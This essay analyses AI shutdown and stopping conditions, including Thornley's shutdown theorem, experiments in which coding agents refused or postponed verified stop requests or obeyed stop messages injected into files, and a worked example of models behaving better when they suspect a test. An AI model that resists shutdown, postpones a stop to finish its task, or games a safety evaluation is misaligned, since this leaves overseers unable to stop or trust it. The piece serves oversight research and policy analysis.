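*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) analyses those early decisions. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is easy to shut down because it presumably doesn't know that people can shut it down, and it couldn't stop them anyway. Thornley is concerned with agents that know about their shutdown button and can affect how likely someone is to press it.

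Such an agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. A press always works in this model, so disobedience isn't the problem. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Its rankings are consistent: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
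- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it expects to follow.
- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about everything else that happens.

Thornley proves that an agent of this kind will reliably try to keep the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed. If it prefers the outcome where the button is pressed, it will try to get the button pressed.

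Suppose an agent that handles support tickets values each closed ticket at 1. It ends the day with 40 closed tickets if the operator presses the button and 100 if not. The chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The three options are then worth

leave: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 70

prevent: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 100 = 94

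cause: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46.

Let P be the value of the pressed outcome and U the value of the unpressed one. If trying to prevent a press lowers its chance from g to f, the agent's expected gain is (g − f)(U − P), which is positive whenever U is greater than P. The proof uses only the agent's rankings, but the numbers make this step easier to follow.

Here the gain is 0.4 × 60 = 24 tickets, so the agent would give up as many as 23 tickets' worth of work to prevent the button press. Another of Thornley's theorems concerns what an agent will give up to prevent shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and places no value on tomorrow unless it finds new facts. It will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. A more patient agent will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

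An agent that valued both outcomes equally would have no reason to touch the button, but Thornley argues that useful agents will rarely be in that position. Suppose the agent could find from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must prefer three in a long run to three in a short one. It can therefore be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of the 36 pairs. This assumes that the agent can compare every pair of runs. One line of research tries to train agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths, with some loss of performance.

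A designer could instead try to make the last of the six assumptions false by training the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley thinks this can't give much assurance. A capable agent could influence a person in many ways, for example with a misleading argument, and training might teach it to avoid only the ways it had already tried. The dislike might also be too weak. In the ticket example, a gain of 24 tickets would outweigh an aversion worth 20.

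Some agents acquire the relevant preference by design, as RLIF's do when they learn to avoid interventions.

### What a request changes

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The command changes what the dog prefers, and a command could do the same for an artificial agent.

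A request gives the agent new information. If an operator suddenly wants the ticket agent to stop, the agent may conclude that it is doing damage. Suppose it now sees a chance c that continuing will cause a loss worth 1,000 tickets. The value of continuing falls to

(1 − c) × 100 − c × 1,000 = 100 − 1,100c,

which is below the 40 for stopping once c exceeds about 5.5%. Thornley's theorem still applies, but it now predicts that the agent will try to bring the shutdown about. Thorstad doesn't mind this, since an agent that is about to cause a disaster should encourage people to stop it.

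Without a request, an agent that tampers only makes a button press less likely, but after one it also defies a person. An agent that cares about people's wishes may object to that even if it doesn't care about the button itself, and it would then violate Thornley's last assumption.

Both points depend on the agent caring about the damage or the person's wishes. Thorstad accepts this, and argues that anyone who predicts resistance has to defend the opposite assumption. The case is strongest for the requests Thorstad has in mind, which come from people who urgently want to prevent a catastrophe. A request from an operator who is closing for the night gives the agent no reason to expect damage. Thorstad's model also assumes that the request comes before the agent decides what to do about the button, so it doesn't cover an agent that acts earlier to keep anyone from asking.

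Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar about agents in situations unlike their training. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits the training data. If such a function makes it best to enter a terminal state, swapping that state's reward with the reward of a state the agent can keep returning to makes it better to continue, provided the agent discounts future rewards little enough. The more states the agent can keep returning to, the rarer the functions that favour shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because models apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

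### Interrupting an agent at work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether coding agents obey requests to stop. It took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what a model did next. It used 50 recordings each from SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (conversations between developers and their coding agents). With seven models, six requests and ten interruption points per recording, there were 63,000 tests.

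One of the six requests was a plain instruction to stop. The other five each gave a reason: a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, resources were being diverted to a production incident (a failure in a live system), a shutdown was scheduled, the task had been cancelled, or the agent had used 95% of its token budget.

An agent should be suspicious of a message that arrives mid-task, since it might be a prompt injection, an unauthorized instruction hidden in the data. Biyani and colleagues therefore signed each request cryptographically and gave the model the fingerprint of the operator's key in advance. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for the signature to be checked before deciding. They counted postponing, refusing, or continuing the task as non-compliance.

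With the check available, non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. Empty and garbled replies count as neither compliance nor non-compliance, so the models stopped in fewer tests than these rates imply. On Terminal-Bench, they stopped in 90.3% of tests overall, and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped in only 71.5%.

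In the benchmark tests, most non-compliant models issued the next command without refusing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss most failures. On SWE-chat, by contrast, about 70% of non-compliant replies explicitly refused to stop or postponed stopping.

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run a smaller version without signatures, on only the two benchmarks. They also hid the emergency-halt message in files and database results that the agent read during its task, where the right response was to ignore it. The last two columns of the table come from these runs.

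| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature | Stopped on hidden requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
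| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, non-compliance rose for every model on at least one benchmark. Part of the rise comes from a change in scoring, because in these runs any reply other than a stop, even an empty one, counted as non-compliance. If every failure to stop counts in both versions, the rate still roughly doubles, from 3.2% to 6.6% on SWE-bench and from 9.7% to 17.3% on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 28.5% with signatures to 6.7% without, perhaps because the longer protocol with signatures gave it more ways to get its reply wrong.

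A model that cannot check who sent a stop request can avoid obeying hidden requests by ignoring genuine ones too, or avoid ignoring genuine requests by obeying both kinds. Qwen ignored every hidden request but also nearly half the genuine ones, while Gemini obeyed nearly all the genuine ones and 26 of the 32 hidden ones. Anyone who can put text in a file that an agent like Gemini reads can probably stop it. The hidden message used the wording that models obeyed most readily when it was genuine, so other wordings might have stopped them less often.

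At least three of the seven models now have successors, which may behave differently. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new model on 13 October. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) mentions Claude Fable 5.2 and three later versions of Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls the latest, GPT-6.2 Sol, the company's "go-to model for everyday work".

### Why the models carried on

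Without signatures, models failed to comply most often with the token-budget warning, in 20.6% of cases on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5 failed to stop in 70% of the Terminal-Bench cases. The message said to stop immediately, but some models took it as a reason to hurry. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A budget is an external bound if a program enforces it, but a message about the budget, like Codex's instruction to wrap up, depends on the agent to comply.

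With signatures, models stopped most often when told that the task was cancelled and that nobody would use their changes, with non-compliance between 0.3% and 1.1%. This fits the calculation above, because a cancellation removes most of the value of continuing.

The production incident supports Thorstad's argument less clearly. It gave a serious reason to stop, yet non-compliance reached 6.1% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 2.2% for the overseer's emergency halt. In 71% of those failures, the model said the request looked suspicious. An agent that doesn't believe a request won't learn from it that continuing is dangerous. The six requests differ in several ways, though, so the data don't show how much the reason itself mattered.

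A separate model sorted the explanations for non-compliance into categories. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 39% of non-compliant replies and said the task came first in 22%. Most of the replies citing suspicion came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in these cases. On SWE-bench, agents gave no reason in just over half of non-compliant replies and said the work was nearly finished in 14%. In one case, Kimi confirmed the signature on a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

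Some of these delays may be sensible. An agent halfway through moving a database should perhaps finish, or at least put the data back. Biyani and colleagues count every postponement as non-compliance, which is reasonable for an emergency stop but harsh for a routine shutdown.

Models' rate of noncompliance on SWE-bench also rose as the work went on, from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench, the rate was highest around the middle and lowest near the end, mainly because Qwen became less suspicious. An operator can't assume that an agent will stop more willingly at one stage of a task than another.

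The models may have recognized that they were being tested. Two other models read the transcripts and estimated the probability that each came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged about 95% or more for the benchmark transcripts. For the SWE-chat transcripts, they averaged 43% before the request and 79% with it, close to the 81% for transcripts from actual use.

These tests measure only whether a model decides to obey a request to stop. The researchers blocked the models' task commands, and a model's reply that it was stopping didn't end any lasting process. The models also couldn't influence whether they were asked to stop. An agent that persuaded its operator never to ask would get a perfect score, so low non-compliance isn't evidence against Thornley's theorem.

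### Resistance or unclear instructions?

The dispute over what such experiments show began with an earlier set, reported by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, they found that several models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, and that the wording and position of the instructions had a large effect.

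Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to solve several maths problems and submit the answers, but partway through it learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted it as compliant only if it asked at once. It complied in 7% of 1,000 runs, and in 84% when they told it beforehand to allow a shutdown. When they also told it that allowing a shutdown took precedence over everything else, and that it should keep asking for problems, it complied every time.

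Gemini still complied every time when the researchers said they would also wipe it and replace it with a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run with the same instructions. Gemini's written reasoning in the failed runs was about finishing the task or saving its progress. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was confused about its priorities and that the experiment gave little evidence of a drive to survive. The company didn't claim that its instructions would work everywhere.

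A commenter on the post objected that the clearer instruction might only have outweighed the model's reason to avoid shutdown, which was to finish the task. An operator can't write an instruction in advance for every situation where that reason might apply. Both sides attribute the behaviour to the unfinished task, but they disagree about whether the same reasoning will lead to wider resistance in more capable agents. For someone who needs an agent to stop today, it matters little whether the agent continued out of confusion or determination.

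Thorstad raised four objections in June 2026 to drawing broad conclusions from Schlatter and colleagues' work. The task involved no catastrophe, or even significant harm. The work covered only one task, in one study. Most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model, Grok 4. Google DeepMind had eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining more clearly what to do.

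The first objection also applies to ShutdownMod, because its tasks are ordinary programming work too. ShutdownMod weakens the second by using many tasks and six kinds of request, although all of them concern software. The third no longer holds in its original form, because Grok 4.6 was among the most compliant models when it could check signatures. But failures are still concentrated in a few models. Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi produced about 94% of all non-compliant replies in the main tests, while the other four models had non-compliance rates of 1.1% or less on every dataset.

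The high compliance rate also supports Thorstad's case against the assumption of equal likelihood. If training had taught the models nothing about such situations, they should have chosen to stop much less often than nine times in ten. But their developers may have trained them on similar requests.

The fourth objection is only partly answered. A signed message reading "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task" seems clear enough, and on SWE-chat 61% of the non-compliant replies came after the model had received confirmation that the signature was genuine. But the instructions listed postponing and refusing among the model's options and did not specify that a verified request took precedence over the task. Some models evidently misunderstood the instructions. In nearly half of the non-compliant replies to the plain stop request on SWE-chat, the model, almost always Qwen, agreed to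 stop but used the command for postponing.

Clearer instructions would probably have prevented many of those failures, but possibly not the quarter of SWE-chat failures in which the model acknowledged the request and wrote that its task came first.

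## Which deployment and sunset conditions depend on those they bind?

Companies and governments also write termination criteria into their rules for AI. A company may hold a model back until its safeguards are good enough, and a law may suspend a duty until technical standards exist. The AI system, its developer, or a whole industry may be able to influence whether such a condition is met.

The parties bound by such a condition may want it met or unmet. A company waiting to release a product wants the wait to end, so it may declare its safeguards ready too early, meeting the condition in name only. An industry exempt from a duty until a standard exists may want the exemption to last, so the danger is that the standard will be postponed indefinitely.

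### Three waits in one announcement

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay on slowing down the development of the most capable AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation and describes steps that Anthropic has taken on its own. Three of these steps are waits:

| Wait | What ends it | What Anthropic decides |
|---|---|---|
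| Before pretraining the next model | January at the earliest, if safety and security have improved enough | Whether they have |
| Before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days after training | Which models count, and when training is over |
| Before general release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests | Whether they are good enough |

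The first wait depends on both a date and a condition. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft and to improve alignment. The company will extend the delay if its progress by January isn't satisfactory, so pretraining has an earliest start date but no deadline.

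Anthropic has a strong incentive to judge its progress satisfactory, since it loses ground to competitors with each further week of delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's present models are also helping to meet the condition for starting to train the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models did much of the finding. If the models overlooked a class of flaws, Anthropic's security would look better than it was, even if no model intended this.

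A date also limits only the activity it applies to. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, and thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

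Anthropic controls when the 14-day wait starts. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which covers the first 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". Developers usually train a model in several stages. Read literally, the commitment doesn't cover research with a partly trained version, or with a model that Anthropic judges not to advance the frontier.

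Parekh notes that safety and security work can use the new model from the first day. That exception is sensible, but some work helps both safety and capabilities research. A program that runs experiments faster, for example, helps researchers in both fields.

Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period for all frontier developers. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Lifland estimates how much each wait would delay automation if developers kept to it while AI was taking over AI research. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The longer wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

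Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop this work altogether, finds the 14 days absurdly short. Even if the point of no return is six model generations away, the waits add up to 84 days. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that its competitors will do the same. That condition depends on the industry. If every company is willing to slow down only once the others do, none will slow down, even if all are sincere. A law could break the deadlock because it would bind them all at once.

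The third wait, the release pause, has no date. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This standard rises as the models become more capable. If Anthropic improved its models faster than its classifiers, its own progress would keep the classifiers below the standard, and the pause could go on indefinitely. But because the pause costs the company sales, ending it too early seems the greater risk.

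Johnson's article describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. That confuses the first wait with the third and gives the release pause a length that Amodei's statement doesn't specify. The mistake is easy to make because people want to know when a pause will end, and a state-based condition doesn't specify a date.

Outside evaluators from METR and two other organizations may be able to tell whether the classifiers have improved, because Anthropic has given them access to its models similar to that of its own employees. But Anthropic apparently still decides whether to resume releases. It also decides whether a much broader condition in the essay has been met. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic would lose most of its business if it changed its mind, which gives it a reason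 not to.

Amodei prefers state-based conditions for legislation. According to Johnson, Amodei's essay considers two ways to slow AI down: limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, and blocking new models until the matching safeguards exist. Amodei is more enthusiastic about the second because it gives companies a reason to build the safeguards. Lifland favours limiting computing power, and thinks disputed judgement calls about which models to block are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

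Both arguments are sound within limits. A company that can release its model only after improving its safeguards will work on the safeguards, but also on looking good in whatever assessment decides whether it can release the model. A company that only has to wait for a date has no reason to do either.

### When do the EU's high-risk duties begin?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on the providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control. The duties cover matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Under the original law, they were to apply from 2 August 2026 for some systems and 2 August 2027 for others. Providers would normally show compliance by following harmonised standards, technical documents written for the purpose, but these were late.

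In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed that the duties start to apply after the Commission had decided that enough support for compliance was available, in the form of standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. The draft wording quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) required "adequate measures in support of compliance".

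According to Cooley's *Proposed ‘Digital Omnibus on AI’ Will Impact Businesses’ AI Compliance Roadmaps* (2025), companies would have six months after the Commission's decision for systems in the listed high-risk areas, and 12 months for systems built into regulated products. Whatever the Commission decided, the duties would apply by 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Cooley also noted that the proposal contained no clear test of adequacy.

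These latest dates were the most important safeguard in the proposal, because an unfinished standard could otherwise have postponed the duties forever. European standards bodies draft the standards in committees that include experts from the companies the duties would bind. No single developer could hold up the work for long, and AI systems had no evident part in it, but the industry as a whole could benefit if the committees were slow. The latest dates limited any delay to 16 months for the listed areas and 12 months for products.

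The Commission had influence too, since it would write some of the guidelines and then judge whether the support was adequate. It would have lost that influence before the latest dates arrived, because the transition periods meant that a decision after 2 June 2027 could not have brought the duties forward for the listed areas, nor one after 2 August 2027 for products.

The EU's legislators dropped the condition and kept the latest possible dates. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Denmark welcomed "definitive deadlines" but wanted guidance at least six months before the duties applied. A spokesperson for the European Parliament told Out-Law, a legal news service, that the legislators chose fixed dates hoping for more clarity and predictability. EEAS's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* confirms 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August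 2028 for those embedded in products.

Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have begun to apply.

The European Commission expects the new timetable to help ensure that standards are in place before the duties apply, but this isn't guaranteed. The drawback of a fixed date is that companies will have to comply without the standards if they are still missing in December 2027.

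Legislators can also move a date, as they have just done. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives the delayed standards as one of its reasons, so the state of the standards did affect when the duties start, through a new law. An industry that is again unprepared in 2027 may well ask for another extension.

But the fixed dates change what happens if nobody acts. A condition based only on the state of the standards would delay the duties for as long as the standards stayed unfinished. With fixed dates, the duties begin unless majorities in Parliament and among the member states agree to stop them, so an industry that wants more delay has to get a law passed, which is much harder than leaving a standard unfinished.

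### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use only the technology that OpenAI developed before reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its board would determine when the company had reached it.

OpenAI therefore controlled two of the four steps of a stop. It built the systems that might meet the criterion, and its board decided whether they had. It also stood to gain from a declaration, because Microsoft's licence would not cover later systems. The danger for Microsoft was empty satisfaction, in which the board declared AGI on weak evidence. The definition gave little protection, since people can dispute what "most economically valuable work" includes.

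The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems were capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. A profit figure leaves less room for interpretation than a definition of AGI, but someone must still judge whether the systems are "capable of generating" that much. The test also has little to do with intelligence, since a system could outperform people at most work and still earn little because competitors offered the same thing cheaply.

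In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made several of their contractual rights depend less on such a declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

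Requiring a panel to confirm AGI moved the decision away from OpenAI, but there was no date by which the revenue share had to end. Microsoft now had an interest in the panel never confirming AGI, and OpenAI had an interest in early confirmation. Both could have tried to influence the panel, for instance through the evidence they gave it. The AI system would also have had some influence, because its test performance would presumably have been part of that evidence.

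The companies removed this condition in April 2026. Under the amended terms, the revenue share runs through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, up to a total cap. OpenAI can no longer end the payments early by declaring AGI, only by paying Microsoft the full capped amount. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

Over seven years, the companies replaced a condition judged by one party with a condition judged by outsiders, and then with dates and a sum of money. They could do this because the clause mainly divided income and rights between them, and a date does that well enough. A date would be a poor substitute if the clause were meant to ensure that somebody had checked a powerful system before using it.

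### GPT-4o's postponed retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested. Some preferred the old model's writing, and others described it as a friend or a source of comfort. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any later retirement. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, and it did so as planned.

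GPT-4o thus stayed in ChatGPT for about six months longer than OpenAI had planned. Its conversations made users fond of it, those users complained, and OpenAI changed its mind. This doesn't require any intention on the model's part, since a popular car or a discontinued soft drink can come back in the same way.

Unlike a soft drink, a chatbot responds to each customer. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which favours traits that people like. Some of those traits may also make people resist a model's retirement. If developers then keep the models that users defend most strongly, they select for models whose retirement people tend to resist, even if no one, including the model, intended this.

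OpenAI decided both times, and it had much more control than the model did. When it announced the final retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure partly reflected OpenAI's own choices, because new conversations started with a newer model by default and only paying users could select GPT-4o. Low use was evidence that few people would miss the model, but a developer that wants to retire a model "once hardly anyone uses it" can cause low use by making the model harder to find.

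The 2026 retirement also shows that a fixed date can hold despite such pressure. There were protests again, and Altman had promised plenty of notice, which two weeks arguably was not. By then, OpenAI had spent months adjusting the newer models' tone in response to complaints, so more users had an alternative they could accept.

### Conditions that depend on safety tests

Under some deployment policies, a company promises to release a model only if it passes a safety test, or to stop using a model if testing shows a dangerous ability. These rules are state-based, and the test measures the state. But recent models often suspect that they are being tested, as those in the shutdown experiments above may have, and may behave differently when they do.

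Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 5% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and in 0.2% when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of the test tasks, the measured rate is

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.68%.

A rule that allows release when the measured rate is below 1% would let this model through, although its rate in ordinary use could be about seven times as high. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only measure the 0.68% more precisely. The model may have learned to be careful in situations that look like tests without trying to get itself released.

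The developer also usually chooses the tests, sets the pass mark and decides how hard to look for dangerous abilities. It can make small changes to a model that fails and test it again, and a rule that counts only the latest result would ignore the earlier failures. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the changes make it no safer, its chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

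An industry can weaken a deployment condition without changing the test for it. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This protects a careful company from losing its market to a careless one. But if several companies have such a clause, the least careful of them can give the others grounds to relax their requirements.

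Here too, much depends on what the rule requires when a test result is unclear. If a model may be released unless a test shows danger, doubt about the result favors releasing a model that recognizes tests, but it counts against release if the developer has to show that the model is safe. The second rule can hold back a harmless model for a long time, because it may be impossible to prove that the model never suspected it was being tested.

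### When a party blocks the condition

Contract law has dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers have. In *Mackay v Dick* (1881), a buyer had agreed to pay for a steam-powered digging machine if it could dig a certain amount in a trial at a particular railway cutting. The buyer then failed to provide a suitable place to dig, so the machine never completed the trial, and the House of Lords ruled that the buyer had to pay anyway.

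Under the prevention doctrine in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, a condition of a party's duty is excused if that party's own breach contributed materially to the condition's failure. For example, a buyer who agreed to pay only if a trial succeeded can't refuse to pay because the trial failed if the buyer wrongly made it fail. Section 162 of the German Civil Code treats a condition as met if the party it would disadvantage prevented it in bad faith, and as unmet if the party it would benefit brought it about in bad faith.

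English courts have recently become more cautious about treating a condition as met when one party's breach prevented it. In *King Crude Carriers v Ridgebury November* (2025), the buyers of several ships failed to provide documents needed to open an account for their deposits, then argued that the deposits had never become due. The UK Supreme Court declined to treat the condition as met. The sellers could claim damages for the breach, but had to prove their loss.

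Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have invoked the prevention doctrine if Microsoft had wrongfully obstructed the expert panel to keep its revenue share. If the doctrine applied, a court could have ended the payments as if the panel had confirmed AGI. But OpenAI would have had to show that the panel might have confirmed AGI without the obstruction.

The doctrine fits the other cases less well. Anthropic's waits are voluntary, and no other party has an obvious contractual right to enforce them. When an industry's standards are late because dozens of committee members were slow, it may be impossible to say who prevented what. An AI system isn't a party to any contract, so a court would have to attribute its actions to the company that runs it. The court might find no breach if the company neither intended nor foresaw those actions.

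Treating a condition as met doesn't make it true. If a company may run a system until an audit is finished and obstructs the audit, a court or regulator can treat the audit as finished and end the permission without causing harm. But if the company may not run the system until the audit is finished, and the auditor causes the delay, the same remedy would let it run an unaudited system. Compensating the company for the delay would be safer.

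## How can an audit find a stopping condition that may never be met?

An auditor can find some faulty stopping conditions in the program around the agent before anyone runs it. Developers often write an agent as a workflow graph, in which each node is a step, such as a call to a language model or a request for a person's approval, and each edge is a permitted move from one step to the next. An auditor can search this graph for places where the agent could get stuck.

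### Searching a workflow for traps

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts the graph from programs written with four common agent frameworks and searches it in both directions. The forward search starts at the entry and marks every node the workflow can reach. The backward search starts at the exits, follows the edges in reverse, and marks every node from which the workflow can reach an exit. Any node with only the forward mark is a trap.

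Here is an example with five nodes:

```
start → work → done
          ↓
       request ⇄ wait
```

The agent works until it is done. If it lacks a permission, it requests access, waits, and requests it again. The developer forgot to connect "wait" back to "work". The forward search from "start" reaches all five nodes, but the backward search from "done" reaches only "work" and "start", so "request" and "wait" are traps from which the agent can't finish. A simpler check for nodes with no outgoing edge would miss them, because each leads to the other.

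In the formal test, a trap is a node with V(s) = 0, and a graph without traps has the AG EF property. Graphs with 5,000 nodes took about a tenth of a second to search. For many of the defects it finds, the tool prints a path that shows the developer how the workflow gets stuck.

Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects, three of which concerned stopping. In two workflows, a branch ended early, for example after drafting an email that no later step would send. In the third, a group of agents took turns brainstorming with no path to the exit. Xavier and colleagues wrote all 18 workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes, so the defect rate of 5 in 18 shows that the tool can find such mistakes. They say it does not estimate how common the mistakes are in real products.

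Business software, where the same check is decades old, provides better evidence of how common the problem is. *Soundness of Workflow Nets* (van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues) cites a study of more than 2,000 business process models, at least 10% of which had errors such as getting stuck. The measured rate depends heavily on the method. In 604 models from the software company SAP, a simple technique found errors in at least 5.6%, and a more precise one later found them in 20.9%. People drew these models for offices and factories, so the figures may not carry over to agents.

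In the original definition, a workflow is sound if every case can still reach the end from any state it gets into, nothing is left over when it gets there, and every step is usable in some case. The first requirement is AG EF again. Checking the second would catch an agent that reports completion while a job it started is still running.

Control engineers call a system with the AG EF property nonblocking. *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows why this may not be enough. In its example, a delivery vehicle can always return to a service area but can also shuttle between two storage zones indefinitely. The paper's stricter property requires every path from an unfinished state to reach a finished one within a set number of steps, N, which rules out endless postponement as well as traps.

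An edge in a workflow graph shows only that the program permits a move, which may never happen. Agentproof treats every edge as usable. This is cautious when it checks for forbidden actions, because an extra path can only cause a false alarm, but optimistic when it checks for exits, because an extra path can hide a trap. If the developer connects "wait" to "work", the example passes even if nobody ever grants the access. A trap found this way is therefore strong evidence of a fault, provided the tool extracted the graph correctly, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that the agent will stop.

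### Searching code for loops without limits

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for a different fault, a loop that can keep calling models or tools without limit. Their tool, IAL-Scan, works in three main steps.

The audit first finds the program's cycles. Many don't look like loops in the code, because one part of the program registers a tool that the framework calls later, or one agent hands control to another that can hand it back. IAL-Scan adds these hidden connections to a graph and looks for groups of nodes that can all reach one another. It keeps only cycles that do something costly, such as calling a model, or that enlarge the agent's stored state.

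It then classifies what controls whether the cycle continues. This may be a fixed rule, the model's output, a tool's result, an outside state, an error, or a mixture. In the open-source project Bisheng, for example, a program calls a model again whenever the model's output includes a request for another web search, and each round makes the conversation longer. The loop can end only when an output contains no such request.

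Finally, the audit checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. Suppose an agent may take at most ten turns per attempt, and a second program rejects poor answers and restarts the agent, with no limit on the number of attempts. Someone who searched the code for "maximum turns" would find the limit on turns but overlook the unlimited restarts.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public projects. It found 340 candidate loops, and a language model then discarded those that looked harmless, leaving 74. Manual review confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects.

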